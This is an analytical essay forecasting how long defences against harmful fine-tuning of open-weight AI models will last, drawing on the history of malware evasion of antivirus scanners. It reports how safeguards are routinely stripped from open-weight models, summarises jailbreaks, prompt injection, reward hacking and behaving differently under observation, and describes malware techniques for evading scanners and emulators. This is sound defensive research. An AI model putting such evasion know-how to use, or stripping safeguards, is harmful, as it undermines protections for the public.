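# How long will defences against hostile fine-tuning last? A forecast from the history of malware evasion

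## What is being forecast, and why look to malware?

Defences against hostile fine-tuning are technical measures that aim to stop people from retraining an AI model for harmful ends. AI developers build some of them into the models they publish, and artists apply others to their pictures before posting them online. None of these defences is permanent. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that an attacker can undo the safeguards of any model with enough further training on enough data, so the most a practical defence can do is make the work laborious. The remaining question is how long a given defence holds, and against how much effort. The older contest between people who write malicious software (malware) and people who make the scanners that look for it is of the same general kind, and its record may help answer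 this question.

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that turn an input into an output. The developer sets them by training, which means adjusting them repeatedly until the model does its task well. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and let people send in questions. Others release models with open weights, which anyone can download, run and change. A hosting site can take down its own copy, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that nobody can recall the copies already on other people's disks. A later repair reaches only users who choose to install it, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also points out.

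Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Suppose a team wants a chatbot in a minority language that the original developer barely covered. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the team downloads an open-weight model and trains it further on text in that language. The weights change somewhat, and the model learns to write the language well while keeping most of its general abilities.

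Harmful fine-tuning is further training of a model to make it produce harmful output or regain a dangerous ability. It uses the same procedure as ordinary fine-tuning, which is why the problem is hard. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that even harmless training data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. Deliberate harmful fine-tuning is common. In a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) counted about 7,000 models on the hosting site Hugging Face whose makers had explicitly fine-tuned them to lack safeguards. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers there and at the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and could defeat the built-in safeguards of all 21. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*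 (2026) estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by only several months. The abilities that those safeguards restrict therefore keep growing.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can put filters around it and ban customers who misuse it. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the filters. A defence that still works after the weights are published therefore has to be in the weights themselves or in the data used to train them.

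Data cloaking protects people who make images or appear in them. An artist, who controls the image files but not the models trained on them, makes small changes to each picture before posting it. The changes are meant to spoil what a model learns, so that a stranger who fine-tunes an image model on the artist's portfolio gets a poor imitation.

Tamper resistance is a property that a developer trains into a model so that later changes to the weights do not easily remove its safeguards. It protects the public from people who would strip those safeguards from a published model. Ordinary refusal training does not provide it, because continued training can weaken or remove the refusals. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) traces the newer defences back to that failure.

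Unlearning also protects the public, but it does so by removing chosen knowledge from the model, for instance about biological hazards. The developer does this with more training after pretraining, the long first stage that uses most of the model's training data. A user who gets past the model's refusals should then find little of that knowledge. Removing it also prevents some legitimate uses, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes making the removal robust as a persistent challenge.

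Pretraining data filtering guards against the same misuse earlier. The developer removes the chosen material from the training data before first training the model, so the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the primary paper on the method, concludes that filtering is a useful safeguard but not an unbreakable one.

### Three senses of durability

Durability means how long a defence keeps working after release, or how much attacker effort it withstands. This definition covers three different quantities, and people who argue about whether a defence "works" are often talking about different ones.

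Calendar time is the simplest measure. It runs from a defence's release to its first public defeat, meaning the first published evaluation that shows the defence undone with resources its intended attackers would have. The dates are easy to check, which makes this the natural unit for a forecast, but the date of defeat depends on somebody testing the defence. Most technical reports for leading open-weight models contain no tests under tampering. Casper and colleagues knew of only one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. An obscure defence can go years without a public defeat because nobody has tried to break it. A defence's real life can also be shorter than the record shows, because an attacker who succeeds in private has no reason to publish.

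The attack budget is the amount of training or computing an attacker uses to undo the defence, measured in training steps, tokens (the word fragments a model reads), computing hours or dollars. *A Few Steps Further* describes this budget as "controlled entirely by the attacker", so a developer who tests a defence up to some number of steps cannot be certain that it will survive one more. Budgets in different units are also hard to compare. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) puts the budget for reversing some protective techniques at fewer than 100 training examples, while studies of data filtering count steps in the thousands. Casper and colleagues observe that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the practical difference may be small. They could not say whether obtaining suitable training data is a real bottleneck, and a budget counted only in computing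 does not account for it.

A defence can also be measured by the share of real attackers it stops. Many people who would misuse a model lack the skill or patience to retrain it, so a defence that any specialist can remove may still turn them away. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) presents a small welfare model in which removable safeguards deter some fraction of opportunistic misuse but also slow down people doing defensive work with the same AI model. Releasing with safeguards is better than releasing without them when the misuse deterred, plus any advantage from avoiding irreversible harm, outweighs that slowdown and the benefits forgone. Either side can be larger, so removability alone does not determine whether a safeguard is worth having. The fraction deterred falls when someone packages the removal into an easy tool, and Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and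 will never say 'no'* (2026) describes this happening with the removal of refusals.

An invented case shows how much the three measures can differ. A small company publishes a model with a defence called Latch. Few people use the model, and no outside group tests it for twenty months, so Latch does very well by calendar time. A university team then undoes the defence in an afternoon for $40, which means Latch was always weak by attack budget. Yet 90% of the people who downloaded the model to misuse it gave up at the first refusal, a respectable result on the third measure, the share of would-be misusers stopped. A year later a hobbyist releases a program that removes Latch with one click, and that share drops to perhaps 10%, although the date of the first public defeat and the computing bill of about $40 stay the same.

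A forecast therefore has to specify which sense of durability it uses. Calendar time is the most common measure in past records, but a date means little without the attacker's budget. The share of attackers stopped matters most for actual harm and is the hardest to observe, because attackers who gave up leave no trace.

### Why malware, and what security history has already contributed

Malware is a candidate guide mainly because the contest between malware authors and scanner vendors is old and its dates are recorded. Companies have sold scanners since the late 1980s. Early products relied on signatures, fixed patterns of bytes that identify known malware. Vendors added heuristic detection, which flags a program by suspicious traits or behaviour instead of an exact match, and later added learned detectors, classifiers trained on labelled examples. Malware authors found ways to evade each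 method, and researchers published them. Forecasters would call this history a reference class, a set of past cases from which a forecast takes its starting rate.

A malware author can also obtain a scanner and test against it in private, as often as necessary, before releasing anything. Someone with a copy of a model's weights can likewise make repeated attempts unobserved. Attackers and defenders learn from each other, so failure statistics for things that merely wear out would be a poor guide to how long defences last. The plainest limit of the comparison is that an antivirus company can update its customers' scanners overnight, while published weights stay as they are.

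Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) have already compared AI safety to the history of computer security in a position paper, *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* They argue that safety training has fallen into a cat-and-mouse game that security engineers would recognise, in which developers patch each method attackers find but similar methods remain. Their main reason is that a defender cannot stay ahead when a new attack takes far less work than a new defence, as is the case for language models. Bloggers keep up lists of working jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), while each new defence takes substantial research and generalises badly.

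They support this with six analogies. Prompt injection, where a user's text overrides the developer's instructions, corresponds to memory corruption, where an attacker's data ends up controlling a program. Memory errors still make up about 70% of reported software vulnerabilities after decades of countermeasures, and the lasting remedies have been formal verification and programming languages that rule such errors out. The hunt for jailbreaks corresponds to the hunt for zero-day exploits, attacks the defender has never seen. Safety training, which developers add after a model has learned everything else, is compared to security in the internet routing protocol BGP, which was designed when network operators trusted one another's announcements and which engineers have struggled to secure since. BGP is also compared to reward hacking, because an operator can gain by announcing false routes,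 much as a model can earn its score in a way its designers did not want. The example for formal methods is NASA's flight software. NASA spends about $30 million a year on 400,000 lines of code, or $75 a line, and gets 0.01 errors per thousand lines, against 15 to 50 in ordinary professional code.

The remaining analogy is with malware. Analysts run suspect programs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, to watch what they do. Many malicious programs check for signs of simulation and do nothing harmful if they find any, and some ransomware does nothing on a machine with a Russian keyboard. Williams-King and colleagues conclude that good behaviour in a test environment is weak evidence about behaviour outside it. They also describe efforts to defend image classifiers, which attackers fool with tiny changes to a picture. About 9,000 papers on that subject produced no satisfactory long-term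 defence.

From this they predict that attackers will keep winning against language models until developers find more principled defences, by which they mean designs with safety built in from the start and, where possible, mathematical guarantees. They also predict that keeping control of advanced models, with reward functions that capture what people want, will be difficult in the long run.

The argument is persuasive about direction but gives no estimate of speed, and "until more principled defences" has no date attached. The one long duration in the paper is for an attack, a stock phrase that overrode the developer's instructions in OpenAI's models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. The paper's cases were chosen to illustrate lessons, not sampled, so they can't be used to compute a rate. The paper is also about jailbreaks and safety training, where the attacker usually prompts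 a model someone else controls, whereas an attacker with open weights can rewrite the model. The malware example concerns programs that hide from a laboratory, so it is little help in estimating how long a scanner stays useful after it ships.

Still, one of their lessons leads to a testable prediction. If security added late is weaker than security built in, then filtering the pretraining data should outlast defences that developers add afterwards. The malware record can help make such predictions more precise because its defences failed at different rates, so we can study which features went with longer life. The image-classifier record is less useful here because every defence in it fell quickly, so we cannot learn from it what makes one last.

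### Has anyone published such a forecast?

We have found no published forecast that uses past defeats to estimate how long a defence against harmful fine-tuning will last, though a few pieces of work come close.

The closest existing work is an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, which estimates how expensive a safeguard must be to break today if it is to hold for three years while computing gets cheaper. If an attacker has a budget *B* and the cost of the attack falls by a factor *r* each year, the cost today must exceed *B* × *r*³. With better hardware alone, *r* is about 1.4 and costs fall 2.7-fold over three years. Adding the efficiency gains from better algorithms raises *r* to about 4.2, and costs fall 74-fold. To keep out an attacker with $10,000 for three years, a safeguard would have to cost roughly $27,000 to break today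 if only hardware improves, and over $700,000 if algorithms improve too. The essay estimates that the fine-tuning withstood by the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200. By that measure, one of the best published defences would not keep out a $10,000 attacker even today.

The $200 figure comes from models of about 7 billion parameters, and the essay acknowledges that nobody had measured how the cost grows with size. It might grow a good deal. But on a model ten times larger, in the fast case, even a safeguard that cost $10,000 to undo at the smaller size would be enough only if that cost rose nearly with the square of the parameter count. For a forecast, the calculation has a greater weakness: it accounts for cheaper computing and more efficient training, but not for a cleverer attack on the particular defence. An adversarial history might help to estimate the effect of such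 sudden, cheap tricks.

Two other works study safeguards without forecasting how long they will last. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates what happens after a universal jailbreak defeats the safeguards on a hypothetical AI assistant, with the modeller choosing the date on which they fail. In its example, risk takes three months to cross the developer's threshold, which leaves time for a planned one-month response. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* collects forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters, who estimated risk and how safeguards would affect it. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities.

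The forecast therefore has to draw on literatures that rarely cite one another. Malware research provides a long record of when defences were defeated. Work on data cloaking and open-weight models provides recent cases for checking any pattern, along with most of the data on attack budgets. None of these literatures has much evidence on the share of real attackers stopped, so any estimate of it will rest more on judgement than on counting.

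## How did malware authors get past signature and heuristic scanners?

Scanners recognise a malicious program by features that stay the same from one copy to the next. Malware authors got past them by working out which features a scanner relied on and changing those, and vendors usually recovered by finding others that had stayed constant. The dates of these exchanges come largely from people who worked for antivirus companies, who saw the events first-hand but also had products to sell.

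### Fixed bytes and changing code

The earliest file viruses, programs that spread by attaching themselves to other programs, made exact copies of themselves. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997), written by an engineer at the antivirus company Symantec, describes how analysts dealt with them. An analyst took each new virus apart, picked out a run of bytes that appeared in every infection and was unique to that virus, and added this signature to the scanner's list. Vendors then made scanners faster by searching less of each file. Most viruses were smaller than 4 KB and sat at the start or end of the host file, so a scanner could read less than 8 KB of each program. Later scanners read only the code that the computer would reach first. With these shortcuts, scanners relied on assumptions about where a virus would be as well as what it would look like.

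Virus writers first responded with encryption. Cascade, a virus for the early PC operating system DOS, encrypted its body with a key that varied between copies and placed a short decryption routine in front. *1986-1987 The Prologue*, a history by the vendor Dr Solomon's, places Cascade among the viruses of those years, while *Advanced Metamorphic Techniques in Computer Viruses* (Beaucamps, 2007) dates it to 1988, when commercial scanners were barely a year old.

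Encryption hid a virus's body but left the decryption routine identical in every copy. According to Nachenberg, most of these routines had at least 10 to 15 distinct bytes, which was usually enough for a signature. But short signatures match harmless files more often, so vendors added a check called x-raying. The scanner tried some simple decryptions on a suspect file and looked for a known virus underneath, which made encrypted viruses easy to catch.

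In 1990 Mark Washburn varied the one part that had stayed constant, the unscrambling routine. His virus Chameleon, also called 1260, was the first polymorphic virus, meaning one that writes a new unscrambling routine for each infection. Each routine does the same job with different bytes, so no fixed signature matches all copies. The trade journal Virus Bulletin published an analysis of Chameleon in March 1990, two to three years after Cascade.

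Analysts responded by writing a separate program for each polymorphic virus to recognise the kind of code it tended to produce. Each program could take days or months to write, and these programs slowed the scanner down and raised more false alarms. Dr Solomon's *1990 The Game Gets More Complex* explains that a detector for Washburn's V2P6, which had a great many possible forms, was much more likely to flag an innocent file than a search for a fixed 24-byte string was. Many products still missed Washburn's viruses two years later.

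In January 1992 an author known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine (MtE), a ready-made component that let other people make their viruses polymorphic without much skill. According to Dr Solomon's *1992 Michelangelo*, the better laboratories quickly shipped a detector that found between 90% and 99% of infections, then one that found them all. *Hunting For Metamorphic*, a Symantec white paper by Ször and Ferrie, cites early tests in which scanners missed as many as 10% of MtE-infected files. Even a small miss rate matters, because if the user replaces only the files that the scanner finds, the virus keeps spreading from the ones it missed. Eventually every file on the machine can be infected while the scanner detects none.

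The cleverest viruses were not necessarily the most widespread. Virus Bulletin counted 138 virus incidents for August 1995. Three involved Cascade, which was about eight years old, while the more sophisticated Chameleon and a virus built with MtE accounted for one each. These numbers are small, but they show that an easily detected virus can keep circulating for years, presumably because many people had no up-to-date scanner.

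### Emulation and metamorphic code

Every copy of a polymorphic virus still had the same body once unscrambled, and a virus has to unscramble itself to run. Beaucamps credits Eugene Kaspersky with working out in 1992 how scanners could use this. In the method, which Nachenberg calls generic decryption, the scanner runs a suspect program in an emulator, a simulated computer where it can do no damage, and periodically searches the simulated memory for ordinary signatures. Because the virus's own routine does the unscrambling, making that routine more complicated no longer helps the virus's author.

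For some years, emulation also made attackers work harder than defenders. A virus writer often spent weeks or months on an elaborate mutation engine, but Nachenberg reported that an analyst with generic decryption could add detection for the result in minutes or hours. Williams-King and colleagues describe the reverse for language models, where attacks take less work than repairs.

Emulation's weak point was that a scanner had to decide how long to run each file before giving up. Running each program for five minutes would catch nearly all polymorphic viruses, but nobody would wait that long, and a very short run would miss viruses that idle before doing anything. Nachenberg found no agreement among researchers on when to stop. He also warned that whole classes of virus could escape emulation and might be no harder to write than existing ones. Virus writers later added code that stalled emulators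 or behaved differently inside them.

A metamorphic virus has no constant body. It rewrites its whole program in each generation, so familiar code never appears in memory for a scanner to find. Beaucamps dates the first such techniques to 1997, five years after emulation. Ször and Ferrie describe a simple Windows example from December 1998 and a far more complex one, Zmist, from about 2001. Zmist also inserted its code throughout the host program's code, so scanners could no longer rely on old assumptions about where a virus would be.

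The number of forms a virus could take was a poor guide to how hard it was to detect. The DOS virus BadBoy could arrange its eight subroutines in any order, for 8! = 40,320 versions. Ghost, discovered in May 2000, had ten subroutines, for 10! = 3,628,800 versions. Ordinary search strings could find both viruses because the code inside each subroutine did not change. The more thorough metamorphic viruses required purpose-built analysis. Ször and Ferrie complain that most products still missed one of them, ACG, from time to time, although it appeared regularly in Virus Bulletin's tests. They add that detecting a single virus known only from research collections could slow a scanner by 5–15%.

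Metamorphic code never became the main threat to users. Beaucamps observed in 2007 that few viruses used the advanced techniques, and those that did were often buggy. Emulation may also have remained effective partly through luck. Windows displaced DOS from about 1996, and Ször and Ferrie recall that this set virus writers back years, because they had to relearn how to infect files. The five-year interval therefore includes a setback that antivirus companies did not cause.

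### Heuristics and packing

Heuristic detection developed alongside these exchanges, with the first products appearing in 1987 and an engine resembling modern ones in 1991. *We Need to Talk About AntiViruses* (Botacin, Ceschin and colleagues, 2020) explains that vendors began guessing whether files were malicious because they could not write signatures fast enough to cover every file. A typical rule flags any program that shows signs of disguise. Such rules work only while malware has traits that ordinary software lacks.

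Packing helped malware get past signature scanners. A packer compresses a program, which then unpacks itself when it starts. Trojan writers, whose malicious programs pose as useful ones and do not copy themselves, first used packers to save space on small disks. Securelist's *The evolution of self-defense technologies in malware*, published by the vendor Kaspersky in 2007, explains that changing even one byte of the original program produces an entirely new byte sequence in the packed file, so a signature taken from the old version no longer matches. A heuristic rule can flag the packing instead, but legitimate developers also pack and encrypt their programs. Botacin and colleagues note that scanners often report those harmless programs as malicious.

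It is hard to say how many years this exchange took, because packing was already in use before anyone needed it to evade scanners. According to Securelist, the use of packing was still growing in early 2007, while polymorphism had become uncommon. A mutation engine is useful in a virus that copies itself from file to file, and most malware had stopped doing that.

Securelist described malicious programs as "ultimately powerless in the face of behavioral analysis", which monitors what a program does instead of reading its code. Kaspersky, which publishes Securelist, was selling antivirus software at the time. The same article weakens the claim by mentioning malware that destroyed itself when it detected a virtual machine, and it predicts more such malware. The examples in Williams-King and colleagues confirm that prediction.

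| Defence | What had to stay constant | What the response changed | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature of the virus body (about 1987) | The virus's code | Cascade encrypted the body (1987–88) | 1 or less |
| Signature of the unscrambling routine (about 1988) | A short piece of code at the front | Chameleon rewrote it in every copy (1990) | About 2 |
| Detector written for one polymorphic virus (1990) | The habits of one author's code | MtE let other authors add polymorphism (1992) | About 2 |
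| Emulation (1992) | The body once unscrambled | Metamorphic viruses rewrote the body (1997) | 5 |
| Heuristics (1987–91) | Traits rare in ordinary software | Packing made malware resemble honest packed programs | No clear date |

The last column counts the years until the first known response, which is the nearest equivalent to a first public defeat but can understate how long a defence stays useful. Signatures met a response within a year, yet vendors still use them alongside newer methods. The starting dates are also imprecise. Nachenberg wrote in 1997 that several companies had adopted generic decryption over the previous two years, and counting from that adoption would shorten emulation's interval from five years to about two. Four intervals this uncertain support an estimate of "up to a few years", but not a more precise one.

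### Why generic methods did not displace the scanner

Two other kinds of product needed no knowledge of particular viruses. Integrity checkers record a fingerprint of each program, called a checksum, and raise an alarm when the program changes. Behaviour blockers stop suspicious actions as they happen. Ször and Ferrie report that neither became as popular as the scanner. They think people were wrong to dismiss both methods as useless after some DOS viruses beat them, but that the methods needed much more thought and technology to work well on Windows.

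Spinellis, a computer scientist in Athens, gives more practical reasons why checksums and restrictions on programs fall short. A checksum helps only if the machine was clean when the user recorded the checksum, and it cannot show whether a newly obtained program is safe. Restricting what programs may do interferes with ordinary tasks like installing software. Many people also run their own computers with full administrator rights and little training, so the restrictions have little effect.

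Scanners stayed in use for so long partly because they were convenient. People could install one on a machine in any condition, check any file with it and mostly forget about it. The length of time a method stayed on the market is therefore only weak evidence of how hard it was to beat.

### What theory rules out

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no scanner can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a perfect scanner exists. A virus writer could then write a program that runs the scanner on its own code and infects other files only if the scanner classifies it as clean. If the scanner classifies the program as a virus, the program infects nothing, so it isn't one. If the scanner classifies it as clean, the program infects files, so it is a virus. The scanner is wrong in both cases, so a perfect one cannot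 exist.

Detecting viruses by their behaviour runs into the same problem as detecting them by their appearance. Cohen's example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable software. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself meets his definition of a virus, and whether it does anything harmful depends on its input, which an observer would have to judge by appearance.

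Cohen also emphasised that every virus has some detector that can catch it, and every detector has some virus that can evade it. In his example, a scanner looks for a virus whose first line is always 1234567, and the virus writer changes the line to 123456. He expected the balance between the two sides to shift and thought it sensible for defenders to use a variety of schemes. He developed the theory in the journal article *Computer Viruses* (1987).

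Real scanners have an easier task than the one in Cohen's proof, since they mostly look for viruses that analysts have already seen. But Spinellis proved that reliably recognising every mutated form of a single known virus of limited length is NP-complete. No known method solves an NP-complete problem quickly in every case.

His proof uses satisfiability, a standard member of that family, which asks whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The formula "(A or B), and not A" has four possible combinations, and only "A false, B true" works. With N variables there are 2^N combinations, so checking them one by one quickly becomes impractical as N grows.

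Spinellis designs a virus that carries a formula, a counter and a flag. Each new copy reads its counter as a combination of true and false values and tests the formula on it. If the formula is true, the copy sets the flag, which stays set in all later copies. Each copy then adds one to the counter, so a virus whose formula has N variables tries every combination in 2^N generations. A file whose counter has reached the end and whose flag is set is a mutation of the original virus only if some combination made the formula true. A detector that always identified such mutations correctly and quickly would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly.

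Both results concern detectors that never make a mistake, which antivirus customers never required. Spinellis points out that a scanner could report every file with the general structure of his virus, whatever the flag and counter contain. It would occasionally report a file that is not a true descendant, but it would run fast and users would probably accept it. Hardness proofs of this kind also concern worst cases, which most virus writers did not produce. Ször and Ferrie found that polymorphic engines were often so much less random than their authors intended that a single well-chosen pattern could catch every copy. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, concludes that a problem that is impossible to solve in theory can still have solutions that work well in practice.

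False alarms limit how short a scanner's signatures can be. Spinellis worried that mutating viruses would leave scanners with ever shorter patterns to search for, and he calculated that an 18 GB disk full of music files probably contains any given 4-byte pattern somewhere. If the bytes are roughly random, such a disk would hold about four chance matches for each 4-byte pattern. The chance of even one match is negligible for a 10-byte pattern, the shortest that Nachenberg mentions for a typical unscrambling routine. A mutating virus can therefore defeat a signature scanner while keeping some constant bytes, as long as they are so few that a scanner searching for them also flags harmless files.

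### How long new malware goes undetected

The dates above show when defenders first responded to whole methods. Researchers have also measured how long it takes to detect a single new malicious file, which is a much shorter period. *CloudAV*, a 2008 University of Michigan study by Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian, tested ten antivirus engines on 7,220 malware samples that a network security company had collected over the year to November 2007. The engines used signatures from the day after collection ended. On average, they detected 82% of the full year's samples, about 60% of those from the last week and 52% of those from the last day. Detection of the last week's samples ranged from about 40% for Avast to about 79% for Kaspersky.

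The study's best-known figure, an average detection delay of 48 days, is easy to overinterpret. Oberheide and colleagues calculated it for one vendor by running a year of weekly McAfee signature files over the same samples. The average covers only the 5,147 samples that McAfee eventually detected. The other 2,073 (29%) were still undetected when the archive ended, so the true average was longer. The figure also measures how quickly a vendor repairs its product, and published weights have no equivalent repair process.

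Security vendors' figures tend to favour their own products. The security company Damballa tested tens of thousands of suspicious files from January 2014 against four leading antivirus products. CIO's *'Zero days' last up to six months for some malware* reports that antivirus vendors added most new malware to their signature databases within 24 hours and 93% within a month, but took up to six months to add the remaining 7%. Damballa's business was finding malware that antivirus software had missed, so it had reason to stress the 7%.

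Between August 2017 and December 2018, Botacin and colleagues gathered malware from a worldwide collection and from a Brazilian incident-response team. They submitted the files to VirusTotal, a service that scans each upload with dozens of engines, and rescanned those new to the service every day for 30 days. On the day of submission, fewer than half of the Windows programs were flagged by any engine. For the worldwide set, the share was 55% after four days, about 65% on day 23 and 100% on day 29. It had to reach 100% because this analysis included only files that some engine had detected by the end of the month.

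Updates can also make a defence worse. Botacin and colleagues found that more than half of the files lost a detection by at least one engine at some point in the month, although over 90% of those files later regained it. They suspect the lapses came from aggressive heuristic rules that vendors later adjusted.

*A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) analysed a much larger data set of 328 million VirusTotal reports from one year. Only 0.3% of new files had no detections at first but were later flagged by several engines. The median delay for these files was 7 days and the mean was 23.8, so a minority took far longer. The 0.3% is a minimum, because the team also identified 190,000 files with no detections that closely resembled known malware and were probably malicious. Two of the four researchers worked at the vendor Norton.

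These first-day figures differ because they describe different populations of files. VirusTotal receives over a million new files a day. About half are harmless, and many of the others are slight variants of familiar malware that engines detect at once. Botacin and colleagues counted only malware that VirusTotal had never seen before. The traps that collected the Michigan samples may have caught programs that had already circulated for weeks. Malware's chance of passing unnoticed therefore depends heavily on how new it is.

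*VirusTotal tips, tricks and myths* (2018) warns that a vendor's installed product may detect a file that its scanner on VirusTotal misses, which further weakens measurements made through the service. Botacin and colleagues acknowledge that versions can differ, and they checked their findings by running some of the products locally.

Using several engines together detects much more malware than using one. In the Michigan data, all ten combined detected 88% of the last day's samples, against 52% for an average single engine, and most of the improvement came from the first few engines added. *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (2024) reached a similar conclusion by simulation and put the best number of engines at three to seven. But attackers can use several engines too. Van Liebergen and colleagues note that malware developers often submit their own work to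 VirusTotal and revise it until no engine flags it.

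## How quickly do learned malware detectors lose accuracy?

Analysts wrote the signatures and heuristics of older scanners by hand, while a learned detector gets its rules from labelled examples. Researchers can train one on old malware, test it on newer malware and plot its accuracy month by month. This gives a more detailed record of decline than the dates when virus writers first beat each kind of scanner.

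Drebin, a much-studied malware detector for Android, shows how training works. It records which features each app has, such as the permissions it requests and the Android functions it calls. An app's score is the sum of its features' weights, and training sets those weights to separate the malicious apps in the training set from the harmless ones as well as possible. The detector then flags any new app whose score passes a cutoff. The labels usually come from VirusTotal. In the main Android studies, an app counts as harmless if no antivirus engine flags it and as malicious if at least four do. Researchers discard apps flagged by one to three engines, which probably makes the tests easier than real use.

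Most studies report an F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of flagged apps that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious apps that the detector flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, and a detector flags 80 apps, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.67. The share of all apps classified correctly can mislead, because a detector that flagged nothing would classify 90% of these apps correctly but catch no malware.

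Researchers have often tested detectors by cross-validation. They shuffle all their samples, train on nine-tenths, test on the remaining tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every tenth. But malware comes in families of closely related programs, so after shuffling, the training set probably contains relatives of most of the test samples, including relatives that appeared later. A detector in real use also has to classify programs from families that did not exist when its developers trained it.

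Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, tested malware detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. Drebin had an F1 score of 0.91 in cross-validation, but 0.58 when they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next two years. For MaMaDroid, which models the order in which an app calls Android functions, the score fell from 0.83 to 0.32. Its developers had reported scores of up to 0.99.

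### Time-ordered testing and Area Under Time

Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for a realistic test:

- Every training sample must be older than every test sample.
- The malicious and harmless apps in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector can score well by telling old apps from new ones, for instance by spotting functions that Android added in between.
- The share of malware in the test must match its share in the real world, which they put at about 10% for Android.

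The last rule matters because F1 depends on the mix of apps. If the hypothetical detector above were tested on 900 malicious apps and 100 harmless ones, with the same false positive and false negative rates as before, its F1 would rise from 0.67 to about 0.75. MaMaDroid's published 0.99 came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malicious.

To summarise a detector's decline in one number, the team defined Area Under Time (AUT):

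AUT(*f*, *N*) = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σ [*f*(*x*ₖ₊₁) + *f*(*x*ₖ)] / 2, summed from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1

Here *f* is a performance score such as F1, *N* is the number of test periods, and *f*(*x*ₖ) is the score in period *k*. The formula averages each pair of neighbouring scores, then averages the results. A detector that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in three successive months has pair averages of 0.85 and 0.75, so its AUT is 0.80. A detector that never made a mistake would have an AUT of 1.

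AUT equals the mean for these scores, but it gives the first and last periods half the weight of the others. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, for example, give an AUT of 0.825, although their mean is 0.80. AUT also doesn't show whether scores rose or fell, since a detector that improved from 0.7 to 0.9 would get the same 0.80 as one that declined from 0.9 to 0.7. AUT is good for comparing detectors over the same period, but forecasting also requires the individual scores.

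### How fast the scores fall

Pendlebury and colleagues found that, over 24 months without retraining, AUT was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a deep-learning detector that uses Drebin's features. An extended version of *TESSERACT* by Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) evaluated Drebin and the deep-learning detector, which it calls DeepDrebin, over four years using 259,230 apps. Both scored about 0.85 in cross-validation, but over 48 months their AUT was 0.50 for Drebin and 0.49 for DeepDrebin.

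Drebin's AUT by year was 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39, so nearly all of the decline came in the first two years. The quarterly figure stayed near 0.75 for nine months, fell to 0.50 by the fifth quarter, and then moved between 0.31 and 0.57 before dropping to 0.14 in the final quarter. Most of the errors were missed malware. In the first two years, Drebin missed 3,716 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 596 harmless ones. Deep learning had looked more durable in an earlier two-year test, but it had no overall advantage when the test covered four years.

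*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a newer collection, testing several kinds of classifier on 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025. With the same type of features as Drebin, the classifiers' F1 scores averaged about 0.90 on apps from the training period, about 0.40 on apps from the nearer future and about 0.30 on apps from further ahead. The scores varied widely between test years, with standard deviations of around 0.3 for the nearer future, so the averages are a poor guide to any one year.

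Windows detectors have lost less accuracy. Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues, in *BODMAS*, collected 57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless Windows programs, with the malware dating from August 2019 to September 2020, and used them to test detectors trained on older collections. One detector trained on files from 2017 and 2018 had an F1 of 98.6% on files from its own collection and 92.1% on those from September 2020. It raised almost no false alarms, so these scores imply that the share of malware it missed rose from about 3% to about 15%. Of two detectors trained on another, much larger collection, a set of decision trees ended the year with an F1 of 95.7% and a deep neural network with 82.9%, which is more evidence that deep learning does not reliably slow the decline.

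Learned detectors may show hardly any decline over a few weeks. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector on a year of files in six formats, most of them Windows programs, and tested it on files from the following 12 weeks. It ranked a random malicious file above a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. It did worse on 75 malware families that were absent from the training data, scoring 0.90 on a measure that combines precision and recall over all cutoffs, where 1 is perfect. It did much worse, scoring 0.57, on 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal had missed at first. Malware made up only 1–2% of the files in these two tests, against half in the main one, which by itself lowers the score. Even so, a detector can do well on average and still be weak against the newest or best-hidden malware.

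Kan and colleagues suggest that Android detectors age faster because Android and its app market change quickly, while Windows and the PDF format are more stable. Harmless software also changes, and *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of Android apps labelled by date, lists developers' habits and updates to Android's functions among the causes of concept drift, although it ranks malware authors' adaptation first.

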